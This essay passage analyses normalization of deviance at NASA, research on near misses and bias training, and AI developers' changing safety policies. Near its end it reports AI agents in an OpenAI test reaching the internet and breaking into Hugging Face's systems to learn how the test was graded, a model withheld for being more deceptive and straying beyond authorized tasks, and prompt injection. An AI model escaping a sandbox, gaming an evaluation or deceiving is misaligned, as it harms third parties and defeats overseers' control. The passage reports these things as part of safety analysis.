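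The earlier decisions resembled the history of the O-rings and the foam more closely than the August decision did, because most of that history also consisted of reviews that closed a problem so that the next flight could go ahead. They looked like ordinary engineering paperwork, since when people closed an anomaly from an uncrewed flight in 2022, no crew was in danger and no single meeting decided whether anyone would live. Nobody in Isaacman's account of those years compares a thruster with an O-ring.

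The lesson that officials cited also fits late decisions better. DeLoach and Nelson both talked about people who had the right information and weren't heard. That happened in both accidents, but listening to dissent helps only if someone already has an objection. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had looked for memos raising concerns about foam and found none. If everyone wrongly agrees that a thruster problem is minor, asking whether anyone dissents will not reveal the mistake.

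The early decisions put the crew in danger before the return trip. The worst moment of the flight came on June 6, when Starliner lost control near the station with Wilmore and Williams aboard. The technical authorities and the memory of two lost shuttles could keep them off the capsule only for the return trip.

It would be unfair to expect NASA to treat every closed anomaly as the next Challenger. Isaacman acknowledged that all major aerospace programs approve exceptions to their requirements, and investigators focus on the ones that caused trouble. But before putting people on Starliner, NASA could have checked whether any part had failed on both uncrewed flights without a confirmed cause. Comparing the two flight records would have been enough to show that the thrusters had.

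### The heat shield on Artemis I

Orion returns from the Moon at about 25,000 miles per hour. Its heat shield is made of Avcoat, a material that chars and gradually wears away, carrying heat with it. On the uncrewed Artemis I mission in late 2022, Orion flew around the Moon and landed safely. Engineers then found that pieces of the charred layer had broken off and left cavities.

NASA first wrote that Orion's heat shield material "wore away differently than predicted". The agency's inspector general was more direct in May 2024, warning that the loss of material could leave the crew without enough protection and that the debris could damage the parachutes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA's Orion Capsule Heat Shield Wore Away in More Than 100 Places*. Amit Kshatriya, a senior official in the Moon program, had said that NASA was not expecting pieces of char to come off.

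NASA investigated the heat shield damage for about two years, rather than calling it a maintenance problem or flying again to see what happened, and announced an explanation in December 2024. The shield's Avcoat gives off gas as it heats up. During Artemis I's "skip" entry, Orion dipped into the atmosphere, rose again and then made its final descent. Gas built up inside the shield faster than it could escape, and the pressure cracked the char, causing pieces to break away.

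Engineers had also blamed trapped gas for the shuttle's foam loss in 1990, but never confirmed it. This time NASA tested the explanation by heating samples of Avcoat in wind tunnels and arc jets, which blast material with extremely hot gas, and reproduced the cracking.

The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* reports that Paul Hill, who led an independent review of Orion's heat shield, began in April 2024 with little doubt that the next mission had a big problem. The tests convinced his team that NASA had recreated the conditions of the flight, according to *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision*. His conclusion is more reassuring because he started out worried and the tests changed his mind.

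The inspector general had reported that NASA was considering two remedies, a modified shield or a different path through the atmosphere. For Artemis II, Orion's first crewed flight, NASA kept the shield and changed the path. In National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, NASA's Rick Henfling described the new "lofted" entry as more gradual, with a less pronounced skip. Orion program manager Howard Hu still expected some char loss, but much less than on Artemis I.

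### Camarda's objection

Charles Camarda was the best-known critic of this plan. He had been a NASA research scientist for two decades before becoming an astronaut, and in 2005 he flew on STS-114, the first shuttle mission after Columbia. He began objecting publicly soon after NASA announced its explanation, and later campaigned against the flight on social media. He told CNN that NASA could have solved the problem long before but kept "kicking the can down the road", as KEYT reported.

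Camarda thought NASA was repeating the reasoning that had led to the loss of Challenger and Columbia. The Space Review also made the connection before the launch, publishing *Normalization of deviance*, an essay about flawed decisions, with a picture of the Artemis I heat shield at the top.

NASA and its critics disagreed mainly about what the tests could predict. NASA had reproduced the cracks in small samples after seeing them in flight. Its models had not predicted the damage on Artemis I, and critics doubted that the same tools could predict how a full-size shield would behave on a path it had never flown. Their main evidence was Artemis I, the only time this shield had come back from the Moon. Another uncrewed flight was the obvious way to settle the matter. Ed Pope, another critic, complained to Scientific American that NASA had neither made such a flight nor changed the material.

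This objection resembles the problem with Crater, the formula that engineers applied to a piece of foam hundreds of times larger than anything in its tests. NASA was in a considerably better position in 2026 because it had measurements from a full-size shield and was choosing conditions that should be milder than those that had caused the cracks, whereas Crater's users were extrapolating to much worse conditions. But the arc-jet tests used samples rather than a whole heat shield, and nobody could be certain that the new path wouldn't cause some other kind of damage.

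Before the flight, Isaacman also arranged a meeting of more than three hours at which NASA's experts went through their data with Camarda and another former astronaut. Isaacman said at the outset that he had already accepted the decision to fly, so the meeting was meant more to persuade the critics than to reopen the decision. NASA still gave them far more access than it had given Columbia's engineers in 2003.

 

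The charge of normalized deviance seems mostly wrong, because NASA had delayed the mission to find the cause of the char loss and had a tested explanation for it. Camarda could still be right that the risk was too high. If so, NASA took that risk knowingly with Artemis II, as it did with the shuttle launch of July 2006. The shuttle's crew could have waited on the space station for a rescue, but a crew returning from the Moon has to reenter in its own capsule.

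By then the heat shield had also become a visible problem, with photographs, an audit and a public opponent. The NASA inspector general's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) described two other surprises from Artemis I that attracted far less attention. Bolts between the crew module and the service module had melted and eroded, and the power system had malfunctioned 24 times. NASA modified the bolts slightly and added thermal protection around them, and it attributed the power problems to radiation. Nothing suggests that it got either of these wrong. But after Starliner's first flight, the thruster problems had also received less attention than the software.

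### What the recovered shield showed

NASA officials said the decision to launch Artemis II was unanimous. The capsule splashed down on April 10, 2026, with its four astronauts safe. The commander, Reid Wiseman, saw "a little bit of char loss" at the edge of the heat shield, according to *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire*.

In a fuller analysis published in October, NASA counted nine places where char had come off, compared with 103 on Artemis I (EconoTimes, *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss*, 2026). This is good evidence for NASA's explanation, because its engineers had predicted that a gentler path would reduce the loss without eliminating it. Two flights can't rule out that the shields themselves differed, and the count doesn't measure how deep the cavities were, but a drop this large would be a strange coincidence if the explanation were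 wrong.

NASA (2026) announced that the shield had "performed as expected". It met the expectations NASA had in 2026, but in 2022 NASA had not expected any pieces of char to come off. Engineers had a good reason to change their prediction. Even so, a change like this can begin to shift the standard for acceptable damage, as happened when NASA began judging foam damage by the program's average. If a later Orion returns with fifteen cavities, someone will have to decide whether to compare that count with nine, 103 or zero.

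### What a safe landing settles

Orion's safe landing in April 2026 is by itself very weak evidence that Camarda was wrong. Before the flight, Pope told Scientific American that the mission would probably succeed, and he put the chance of a heat shield failure somewhere between one in five and one in 50.

The crew's safe return could hardly show which side was right, because both sides expected it. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that Pope's highest figure was right and that the risk was practically zero. A safe landing had an 80 percent chance in the first case and a nearly 100 percent chance in the second. After seeing one, this person should raise the probability that the risk was negligible from 50 percent to about 56 percent (1 ÷ 1.8). With Pope's lowest figure, it would rise only to 50.5 percent.

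The condition of the shield is much more informative, because the two sides had reason to expect different damage. It supports NASA's account of the mechanism, but it doesn't show that NASA was right to test that account with four people aboard. That depends on what the agency knew before launch and how much risk the mission was worth.

Judging a decision by its result can also make caution look unnecessary, as it did with Starliner. The empty capsule landed safely in September 2024, so Wilmore and Williams would apparently have survived the trip, and NASA seemed to have kept them in space for months for nothing. Stich said after the landing that leaving them on the station had still been right because NASA had not been confident in the thrusters. He was correct to defend the decision by what NASA knew at the time.

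The investigators later revealed that one of the crew module's own thrusters failed during the descent. If its only backup had failed too, anyone aboard would have died. Nobody had predicted this failure. NASA had kept the astronauts off the capsule because managers were worried about the service module's thrusters, which have a different design and kept working, so the failure does not prove that NASA chose well.

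## Experiments on whether knowing about an error prevents it

NASA officials said the memory of Challenger and Columbia influenced how they decided about Starliner's crew in August 2024, but nobody can compare their decision with what managers who had never heard of either accident would have decided. An experimenter can get closer to that comparison by giving two groups the same problem and teaching only one of them about the error. Nobody seems to have done this for normalization of deviance. But researchers have studied how people react to near misses, which are events that could have ended in disaster and didn't, partly by luck. They have also tested whether training makes people less prone to other errors of judgment.

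### How people judge a lucky escape

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than by what the person knew when making it. Near misses are useful for studying this bias because a bad decision can still end well. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants gave the manager similar ratings after a success and a near miss, and significantly different ratings only after a failure.

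By that standard, the managers who cleared STS-113 with two weak slides did a good job, because the shuttle returned safely. An organization that rates people this way gives them little reason to look into a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley thought both the manager and the organization lost a chance to learn.

In a second set of experiments, people who had information about near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggested that after near misses, people felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less probable. The analysis favored this explanation over Bayesian updating, which could have justified the riskier choice. In Bayesian updating, a person lowers their estimate of a risk a little after each harmless outcome, because the outcome is some evidence that the risk is low.

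Dillon and Tinsley speculated that people judge how risky something feels by association but estimate its probability by applying rules, so one can change without the other. If so, correcting people's arithmetic won't be enough. A manager could accept every step of the foam calculation, agree that a hundred safe flights don't rule out a dangerous level of risk, and still feel calmer about the next launch.

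Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from this effect. Newswise reported on later experiments, led by Dillon, with members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss chose less insurance than people who hadn't, and some chose none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a possible hurricane if they had escaped an earlier one by chance. The experts presumably knew that a lucky escape doesn't make the next storm weaker, but knowing this didn't remove the effect, though it may have reduced it.

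These experiments differ greatly from a Flight Readiness Review. Participants answered questions about situations the researchers had set up, with no crew or career at stake. Engineers who work with a part for years also know much more about it, which could make them more careful or give them more reasons to relax.

### Messages from above

Dillon and her colleagues next looked for ways to make people take near misses more seriously. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies with MBA students and with NASA managers and contractors. Participants judged near misses more critically after receiving messages from the organization.

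That is encouraging because sending messages takes little effort. But rating a fictional project more harshly is much easier than challenging one's own managers. Rodney Rocha wrote an e-mail about the foam strike that quoted NASA's safety posters, but he didn't send it.

A larger group that included Dillon and Peter Madsen, a business professor at Brigham Young University, later studied an organization's "climate for safety" in *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (2016). According to Design World, they found that people recognized more near misses when the organization emphasized a project's significance, and when its leaders emphasized safety relative to goals such as efficiency. Part of the evidence came from anomalies recorded on NASA's uncrewed missions between 1989 and 2010. Columbia's last flight came during a period when NASA was reporting few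 near misses.

Those records describe what real engineers did, but they make it harder to identify the cause. When leaders emphasize safety, they may also add inspectors or relax the schedule, either of which could lead to more reports. The number of problems can also change.

If the finding is right, though, people in these studies noticed more when they had reason to think that safety mattered to the organization, without needing to be taught a new concept. This suggests that many of them could already recognize a near miss. Teaching them a term might work mainly by signaling that their leaders care, in which case its effect would probably disappear once the leaders' attention moved elsewhere.

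### How caution fades

Some evidence suggests that NASA's attention faded twice. In a 2013 conference paper, Dillon, Madsen and two colleagues charted the anomalies NASA reported on shuttle missions before and after each accident. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, describe the result as a downward trend, with far more anomalies reported on the initial missions than on those before the disasters. Dillon's group thought NASA had probably come to see many anomalies as normal rather than fixing them.

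A falling count of anomaly reports can't by itself establish forgetting, because reports should also become rarer as engineers fix a new vehicle's faults. But at least once, managers lowered the count without changing anything on the tank, by assigning the foam ramp loss on STS-112 an "action" instead of classifying it as an In-Flight Anomaly.

This is an unusual kind of forgetting, because everyone at NASA still knew that foam fell off but had stopped finding it strange. Other industries seem to have similar trouble. According to Sedlar and colleagues, one author on industrial safety observed that departures from procedure often increase with the time since the last accident. Interviews suggested that experienced pilots got used to flying in bad weather and took more risks than novices.

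Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley also studied how airlines learn from near misses. According to Georgetown University's account of that work, they warn that success tends to make organizations complacent, because organizations turn their current practices into routines and search less for improvements. In *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), Madsen advises airline staff to look for events that the industry once considered unacceptable but that now happen so often that people accept them.

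Madsen's advice is close to Vaughan's definition rewritten as an instruction. It is more useful than the definition alone because people who follow it know where to look. At NASA in 2002, they could have started with the original rule against shedding debris. But Madsen didn't report that airlines had tried the advice and become safer.

### Ninety minutes of training

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) acknowledged that early attempts to train people out of biases had little success, but they reported two experiments in which a single session had medium to large effects. Participants either played a computer game or watched an instructional video. The game worked better, and its effects were still detectable in online surveys up to three months later.

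The game makes players commit a bias, whereas a video mostly tells people about it. Players of *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes* search for a neighbor caught up in a corporate fraud. They make eight decisions that tend to bring out confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes. After each episode, experts define the bias and give examples, and players see how biased their own choices were. They then do practice problems. One type teaches them to test a rule such as "if P, then Q" by looking for a P without a Q.

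The psychologist Daniel Kahneman doubted that such training would help outside the laboratory. People might avoid a bias when a test reminds them of it, but nothing reminds them when they make real decisions. Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti discuss this objection in *Rewiring decision-making* (2024). They had tried to answer it five years earlier with a test modeled on Challenger.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, used a business case about a car race. The leader of a racing team must either race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw and take a certain loss. One graph, which looks inconclusive, shows the temperatures at which engines failed. A second graph shows the races without failures. Only someone who compares the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold. Thiokol and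 NASA made the same mistake the night before Challenger's launch by looking only at the flights with damage.

The participants were graduate business students at HEC Paris. Almost all of them volunteered for free training that the school said could improve their managerial decisions, and they chose when to attend. Some therefore played the game before they got the case in class, and others were due to play it afterwards. Different staff ran the game and the case, and nobody told the students that they were connected. The researchers excluded students who might have known the case, which left 290.

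| Group | Students | Chose to race |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 108 | 72.2% |
| Trained | 182 | 58.8% |
| Trained up to 11 days before | 125 | 56.8% |
| Trained 43 to 52 days before | 57 | 63.2% |

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, trained students were 13 percentage points less likely to race. The abstract on the journal's site gives this as a 19 percent relative reduction, which fits the raw figures, though the article as first published gave 29 percent. If the training caused the difference, it changed the decision of about one student in seven or eight. Because the sample is small, the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 2 to 24 points.

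This is the best evidence that training can prevent an error like the one made before Challenger, because the students had no reminder and the problem looked nothing like the game. Still, most of the trained students chose to race with an engine that was almost certain to fail.

Since the students picked their own sessions, the more careful ones might have signed up early. The trained group scored a little higher on a test of whether people stop to question an intuitive answer, but the result held when the researchers adjusted for those scores and for grades. It also held among the 94 students who played the game within three days before or after the case. In that group, 48 percent of the trained students chose to race, compared with 73 percent of the untrained students. These checks make self-selection a less likely explanation, though the researchers had not registered their analysis in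 advance and random assignment would have been better.

The data can't really support Sellier and colleagues' further conclusion that the effect was as strong after six weeks as after a few days. The students trained earliest chose to race somewhat more often than those trained recently. There were only 57 of them, so their nine-point advantage over the untrained group could easily be chance. The effect may have lasted in full or faded by half.

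A more serious problem is that withdrawing was the better answer and also the more cautious one, so training that made people generally timid would have produced the same result. The researchers tried to rule this out by showing that the trained students' lower confidence didn't explain their choices, but a person can be both confident and cautious. A second case in which racing was the right choice would have been a better test. NASA would need to know whether the training improves judgment or only makes people more cautious, because an agency that became more cautious about everything would cancel good launches too.

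In their written explanations, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07. They did not give significantly more arguments against racing, and they paid no more attention to temperature, which should have decided the matter. The training may therefore have made them less eager to justify racing without making them better at finding the danger. They may also have written their reasons to fit a choice they had already made. The engineers on the Challenger teleconference were already worried about the cold, and this result gives little reason to think the training would have led anyone there to check the undamaged flights.

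### Does learning about bias make people overconfident?

People usually notice biases in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. A manager who learns about normalization of deviance might therefore see it in other departments and conclude that their own is fine.

Sellier and colleagues measured the blind spot in 225 of their students right after the case. A score of zero means people consider themselves as biased as everyone else. Untrained students scored 1.27 on average and trained students 0.88. The trained students were also less confident in their decisions about the race. The training seems to have made them humbler, though on average they still thought they were less biased than others.

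It also reduced correspondence bias, the tendency to explain people's behavior by their character when the situation explains it better. Two administrators at Vaughan's dinner with NASA had shown this bias when they talked about engineers' personalities.

This is some evidence against the worry that awareness makes people feel immune. But the students had just seen a record of their own mistakes, which makes it hard to keep feeling superior. Someone who reads a definition or hears about Challenger gets no feedback on their own mistakes. The equivalent at NASA would have been to give managers a list of the foam anomalies they had closed themselves, along with what they had written each time.

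### Research on normalization of deviance itself

None of these experiments taught anyone Vaughan's concept. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 for research on normalization of deviance in high-risk industries and kept 33 papers, 14 of them about healthcare. None of the 33 measured the effect of teaching people the concept. Most discussed it or used it to interpret accidents, and 21 relied on secondary data. Only one, a 2017 study of hospital wards, evaluated an intervention, and it couldn't measure the size of any effect because it used observation and two focus groups.

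The review could have missed relevant studies, because Sedlar and colleagues left out 20 papers whose full text they couldn't get and excluded work on less dangerous industries. But they noted that several of the papers they did include also reported a lack of applied research. A quarter of a century after Vaughan's book, the field had many examples of the pattern but almost no tests of what prevents it. Likewise, thousands of people attended the Navy's Challenger seminar, but nobody has reported comparing them with similar people who didn't.

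The review is still useful for thinking about when naming normalization of deviance could help. Some people in these papers were largely unaware that they were deviating, while others knew and felt justified. Anesthesia staff sometimes disconnect a patient's monitors before the patient has fully woken up, to get the operating room ready for the next case. Firefighters have defended wearing protective gear incorrectly because they think it gets in the way of saving lives. These firefighters already know they are breaking the rule, so if told that they have normalized a deviance, they would reply that the rule is wrong, and sometimes they might be right.

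Many of the causes in the review also have little to do with awareness. Hospital staff wash their hands less when the washing stations are in inconvenient places, and moving the stations would probably help more than teaching staff about Vaughan's work. On some railway journeys, drivers pass caution signals the whole way, so the signals stop meaning much to them. According to several papers, a new protective measure can also encourage people to take shortcuts because they feel safer. Nobody has tested whether a safety course can have this effect, but it seems possible if managers think the course has dealt with the problem.

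### From one person to an agency

A modest effect on individuals could matter a lot in an organization that makes the same decision repeatedly. If a recurring problem came up at five reviews, each with a different manager deciding alone, and the managers behaved like the students in the racing case, the chance that all five would let the work continue would be about 20 percent without training (0.722 to the fifth power) and 7 percent with it (0.588 to the fifth power). In that case, training would prevent most of the long runs of acceptance that Vaughan described.

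This estimate is far too optimistic because it assumes that the decisions are independent. In Vaughan's sequence, each approval becomes a precedent for the next, and if Dillon and Tinsley are right, each harmless outcome also makes people feel safer. The fifth manager would therefore face a more reassuring record than the first, and would probably have learned what counts as normal from the other four. The effect of training would have to grow over the years to offset these pressures, but the evidence from HEC Paris covers less than two months.

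The students were also given both graphs and only had to compare them. Nobody at NASA had put the evidence about foam together like that. Training can make a person more willing to look for evidence against a favored conclusion, but a trained manager at the review for STS-113 would still have had to ask for an analysis that nobody was responsible for producing.

So the results apply best to a situation like the Challenger teleconference, where a few people have to make one decision with evidence they could assemble that evening, and much less well to the years of paperwork before it. The near-miss research is more relevant to those years because it examines how people's judgment changes after things turn out fine, but the remedies it supports depend on leaders who keep insisting on safety.

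Sedlar and colleagues suggest experiments with fictional scenarios based on people's own workplaces. To test Vaughan's idea, researchers would need to extend these into a series of launches in which damage slowly gets worse and each team inherits the last team's reasons for accepting it. They could teach some teams the term "normalization of deviance", give others a rule that stops work at a fixed level of damage, and see which teams stop before the part fails. They would also need some series in which the damage is harmless, to find out how many safe launches each method would prevent.

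## AI developers, who knew the term in advance

Nobody has run an experiment on teaching people about normalization of deviance, but AI developers offer a rough substitute. People in their field were writing about the concept before AI had caused any disaster comparable to the loss of a shuttle. Dan Luu's *Normalization of deviance* (2015) used anecdotes from Luu's own jobs to argue that software companies had come to tolerate bad practices. The security expert Bruce Schneier applied the idea to computer security in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (2016).

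In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the term to the way companies use large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models don't follow instructions reliably, and an attacker can mislead them by hiding instructions in a web page or e-mail, which is called prompt injection. Companies let the models take consequential actions anyway. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes Rehberger's explanation that this mostly goes well, so companies gradually drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger thought they were mistaking the absence of a successful attack for robust security, much as NASA had misread its safe flights. Willison had long wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it did serious economic harm.

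Anyone at an AI company could have read these essays, but there is no public sign that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, taught the concept to the people who approve new models. The field had roughly reached the *term taught* degree of awareness, but the companies may not have.

### The argument that AI companies are drifting

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are prone to drift toward failure however capable their models become, and that a company could complete all its safety procedures and still cause a catastrophe. They base this on Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. They draw four mechanisms from these cases and earlier research, then look for them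 in AI.

Production pressure comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China. It leads people to treat safety work as an obstacle, and those who urge caution have to prove their case, as the engineers did before Challenger's launch. The second mechanism, false assurance from prior success, comes from tests as well as experience. When a model passes its evaluations and then causes no disaster, people take this as proof that the model and the evaluations are good, and they use it as the baseline for the next, more capable model.

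Barkett and colleagues borrow the idea of structural secrecy from Vaughan. Safety researchers, product teams and executives work separately, so a warning may not reach the people deciding on a release, or may reach them without the authority to change anything. They think the last mechanism, the erosion of independent oversight, is perhaps the most advanced. Companies define their own safety policies, run the tests and enforce the results. Boeing's own employees similarly did much of the certification work that a federal regulator was supposed to oversee.

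The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. Competition among AI companies is obvious. As evidence of structural secrecy, Barkett and colleagues point to researchers who resigned and publicly accused their employers of putting products ahead of safety. But the employers may have heard some of those researchers and overruled them, which is a different problem from information getting lost. "Erosion" is also an odd word for oversight that Barkett and colleagues describe as embryonic. And their list omits the beliefs that a group builds up as it makes decisions together, which Vaughan used to explain why engineers sincerely believed the joints were safe.

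Their remedies include safety teams that can halt a release even if managers under pressure to ship object, written answers to every formal safety objection, and outside evaluators who don't depend on a developer's cooperation. They also want developers to release models in stages and to require new evidence of safety before each one. They call naming the dynamic, and teaching it to staff, "a prerequisite for the other interventions to function".

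That claim is too strong. The Navy's SUBSAFE program gave separate offices the power to stop a submarine's certification, and its reviews caught slipping standards in the 1980s, before Vaughan had introduced the term. Barkett and colleagues support their claim partly with the review by Sedlar and colleagues, which did not test it. A weaker version is more plausible. Managers who believe that reckless people cause accidents may see no reason to accept limits on careful people like themselves, and Vaughan's explanation gives them a reason.

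Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the other weak point in their argument, which is that AI developers are far more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage, and that some even make talking about safety part of their commercial identity. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness can't prevent normalization while the structures that produce it remain, but they concede that this is "easier to assert than to verify empirically". They also admit that the full evidence for their theory appears only after a disaster. If a company stays safe, someone who believes the theory can therefore always say that the failure hasn't come yet.

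### Do safety policies follow evidence or rivals?

To get around this, Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test. AI companies revise their safety policies often and in public. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety, and its limits should become more precise or stricter. If it is normalizing deviance, its revisions should follow competitors' moves, the language should become more permissive, and clauses that adjust for competition should become entrenched. They leave this analysis to future work, but three policy changes show how it might go.

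OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which model abilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. On April 15, 2025, it replaced this with a rule that it could release a model with "High" capability, such as the ability to help novices make known biological weapons, once safeguards had "sufficiently minimized" the risk. The old limit also applied to a model's risk after OpenAI had added safeguards, so a dangerous model with good enough safeguards could have passed under either version.

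A new clause about rivals in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was more of a departure. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the facts and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI reasoned that the rival's release would already have increased the danger and limited what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. If two companies both followed the clause, its conditions would stop them from endlessly lowering their requirements in response to each other. But the least careful developer would set the minimum for everyone else, just as NASA judged each foam loss against the last one instead of against the original rule.

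OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for safeguards. In the framework itself, OpenAI mentioned the growing number of companies building similar models, its own more frequent releases, and what it had learned in the previous year. It also created a separate category for AI's ability to speed up AI research. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi objected that OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, the danger that a model could talk people into almost anything. OpenAI argued that this needed solutions from society as a whole, and Zvi replied that this didn't excuse the company. By Barkett and colleagues' test, the revision was mixed, though the clause on rivals is what they would expect from normalization.

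Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Under Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, and is quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Anthropic would delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The commitment therefore lapses in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has a significant lead.

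Firstpost reported that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons for revising its policy. An executive quoted by Semafor said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said the revision resulted from more than two years' experience with the policy and was meant to make its decisions more transparent.

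Outsiders disagreed about how bad this was. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, emphasized that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards. Anthropic had also added regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. A company that expects to break a promise under pressure is arguably more honest if it withdraws the promise first. Still, the new policy was a step away from the *rule attached* degree of awareness, because it replaced a trigger for stopping with a decision left largely to Anthropic's judgment of the AI race.

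The third change instead made the rules stricter. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had got onto the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part, to find out how the test was graded. Separately, OpenAI found early signs that its coming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. In response, OpenAI announced the stricter rules on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

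OpenAI had previously monitored mainly the AI agents used inside the company and its largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It now required monitoring for all training and testing in which its stronger models could operate software tools, and estimated that this added about 20 percent to the cost of the computing covered. It also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. This change followed new safety information and made the rules stricter, so it counts as learning. But OpenAI learned only after its agents had attacked another company, and NASA had also been good at tightening its rules after accidents.

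### Problems with the test

The timing of a revision soon after a competitor's announcement is weak evidence that competition caused it, because AI companies make announcements so often. If rival companies together made one major announcement every two weeks on average, at random times, about 88 percent of all dates would have at least one in the preceding 30 days (1 − e^(−30/14)). Most revisions would therefore closely follow a competitor's announcement, even if they were made for other reasons. To test whether competition played a role, a study would have to compare the revision dates with dates on which companies changed nothing.

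NASA's own history shows a more serious flaw in the test. NASA loosened its standards for O-ring damage after engineers had analyzed new damage, not after a rival's launch, so the timing suggests that it was learning from new safety information. Only the direction of the changes suggests a problem, and even that isn't conclusive, because engineers sometimes relax a limit after finding good evidence that it was too strict. Whoever applies the test must therefore check whether the evidence justified the change, which requires much more than a list of dates.

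The test also can't distinguish normalization from a deliberate concession. Anthropic's executives knew they were giving up a safety commitment, said so, and defended the decision in public. Their decision was closer to Michael Griffin's choice to launch the shuttle in July 2006 over two "no-go" votes than to twenty years of closing foam anomalies. It could become normalization later if people who join after the change never think of a pause as something the company once promised.

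Frequent revisions make that more likely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 8, 2026, four numbered versions after the one from February. It includes a dated changelog going back to September 2023, so anyone can still compare the latest text with the first. NASA's engineers could have compared each flight with the original rule against shedding debris, but they mostly compared it with the previous flight.

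### What the companies stopped

The companies' conduct in 2026 is a better guide than their policies, and some of it was more cautious than NASA's. OpenAI's clearest test came from its April 2025 promise to "halt further development" of any model with "Critical" hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. "Critical" roughly meant that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached that level.

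The rule led OpenAI to move some of Astra's training and testing into more secure environments and keep much of the rest paused until it could do the same there. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it put its largest planned run on hold. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level and would need stronger safeguards.

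It is debatable whether this was the promised halt, since some of the work on Astra continued. That depends on whether the safeguards OpenAI had specified by then were good enough, which was for OpenAI to judge. In 2025 OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became this dangerous, but eleven days after its conclusion about Astra, it was still promising the update.

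The framework is also weak on who can stop the work. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations, which the company's top executives can approve or reject, with oversight from a board committee. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, advised OpenAI to end its executives' power to overrule the group. The group has about as much authority as NASA's chief engineer had in 2006, and less than the engineering office in SUBSAFE.

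One of OpenAI's new rules comes closer to *rule attached* than anything in its framework. If automated monitoring detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. During Columbia's last flight, engineers had to prove there was danger before managers would act. This rule makes uncertainty a reason to stop, and it doesn't require anyone to recognize a pattern. However, OpenAI only "expects" the teams to pause, and frequent false alarms could teach people to dismiss alarms quickly.

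In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. This case also belongs near *rule attached*, because a model failed a standard and the company accepted a delay as a result. In October 2002, by contrast, NASA's managers responded to the foam loss on STS-112 by choosing a label that let the next launch go ahead. The evidence from OpenAI would be stronger if outsiders knew exactly what the standard was and whether executives could have waived it.

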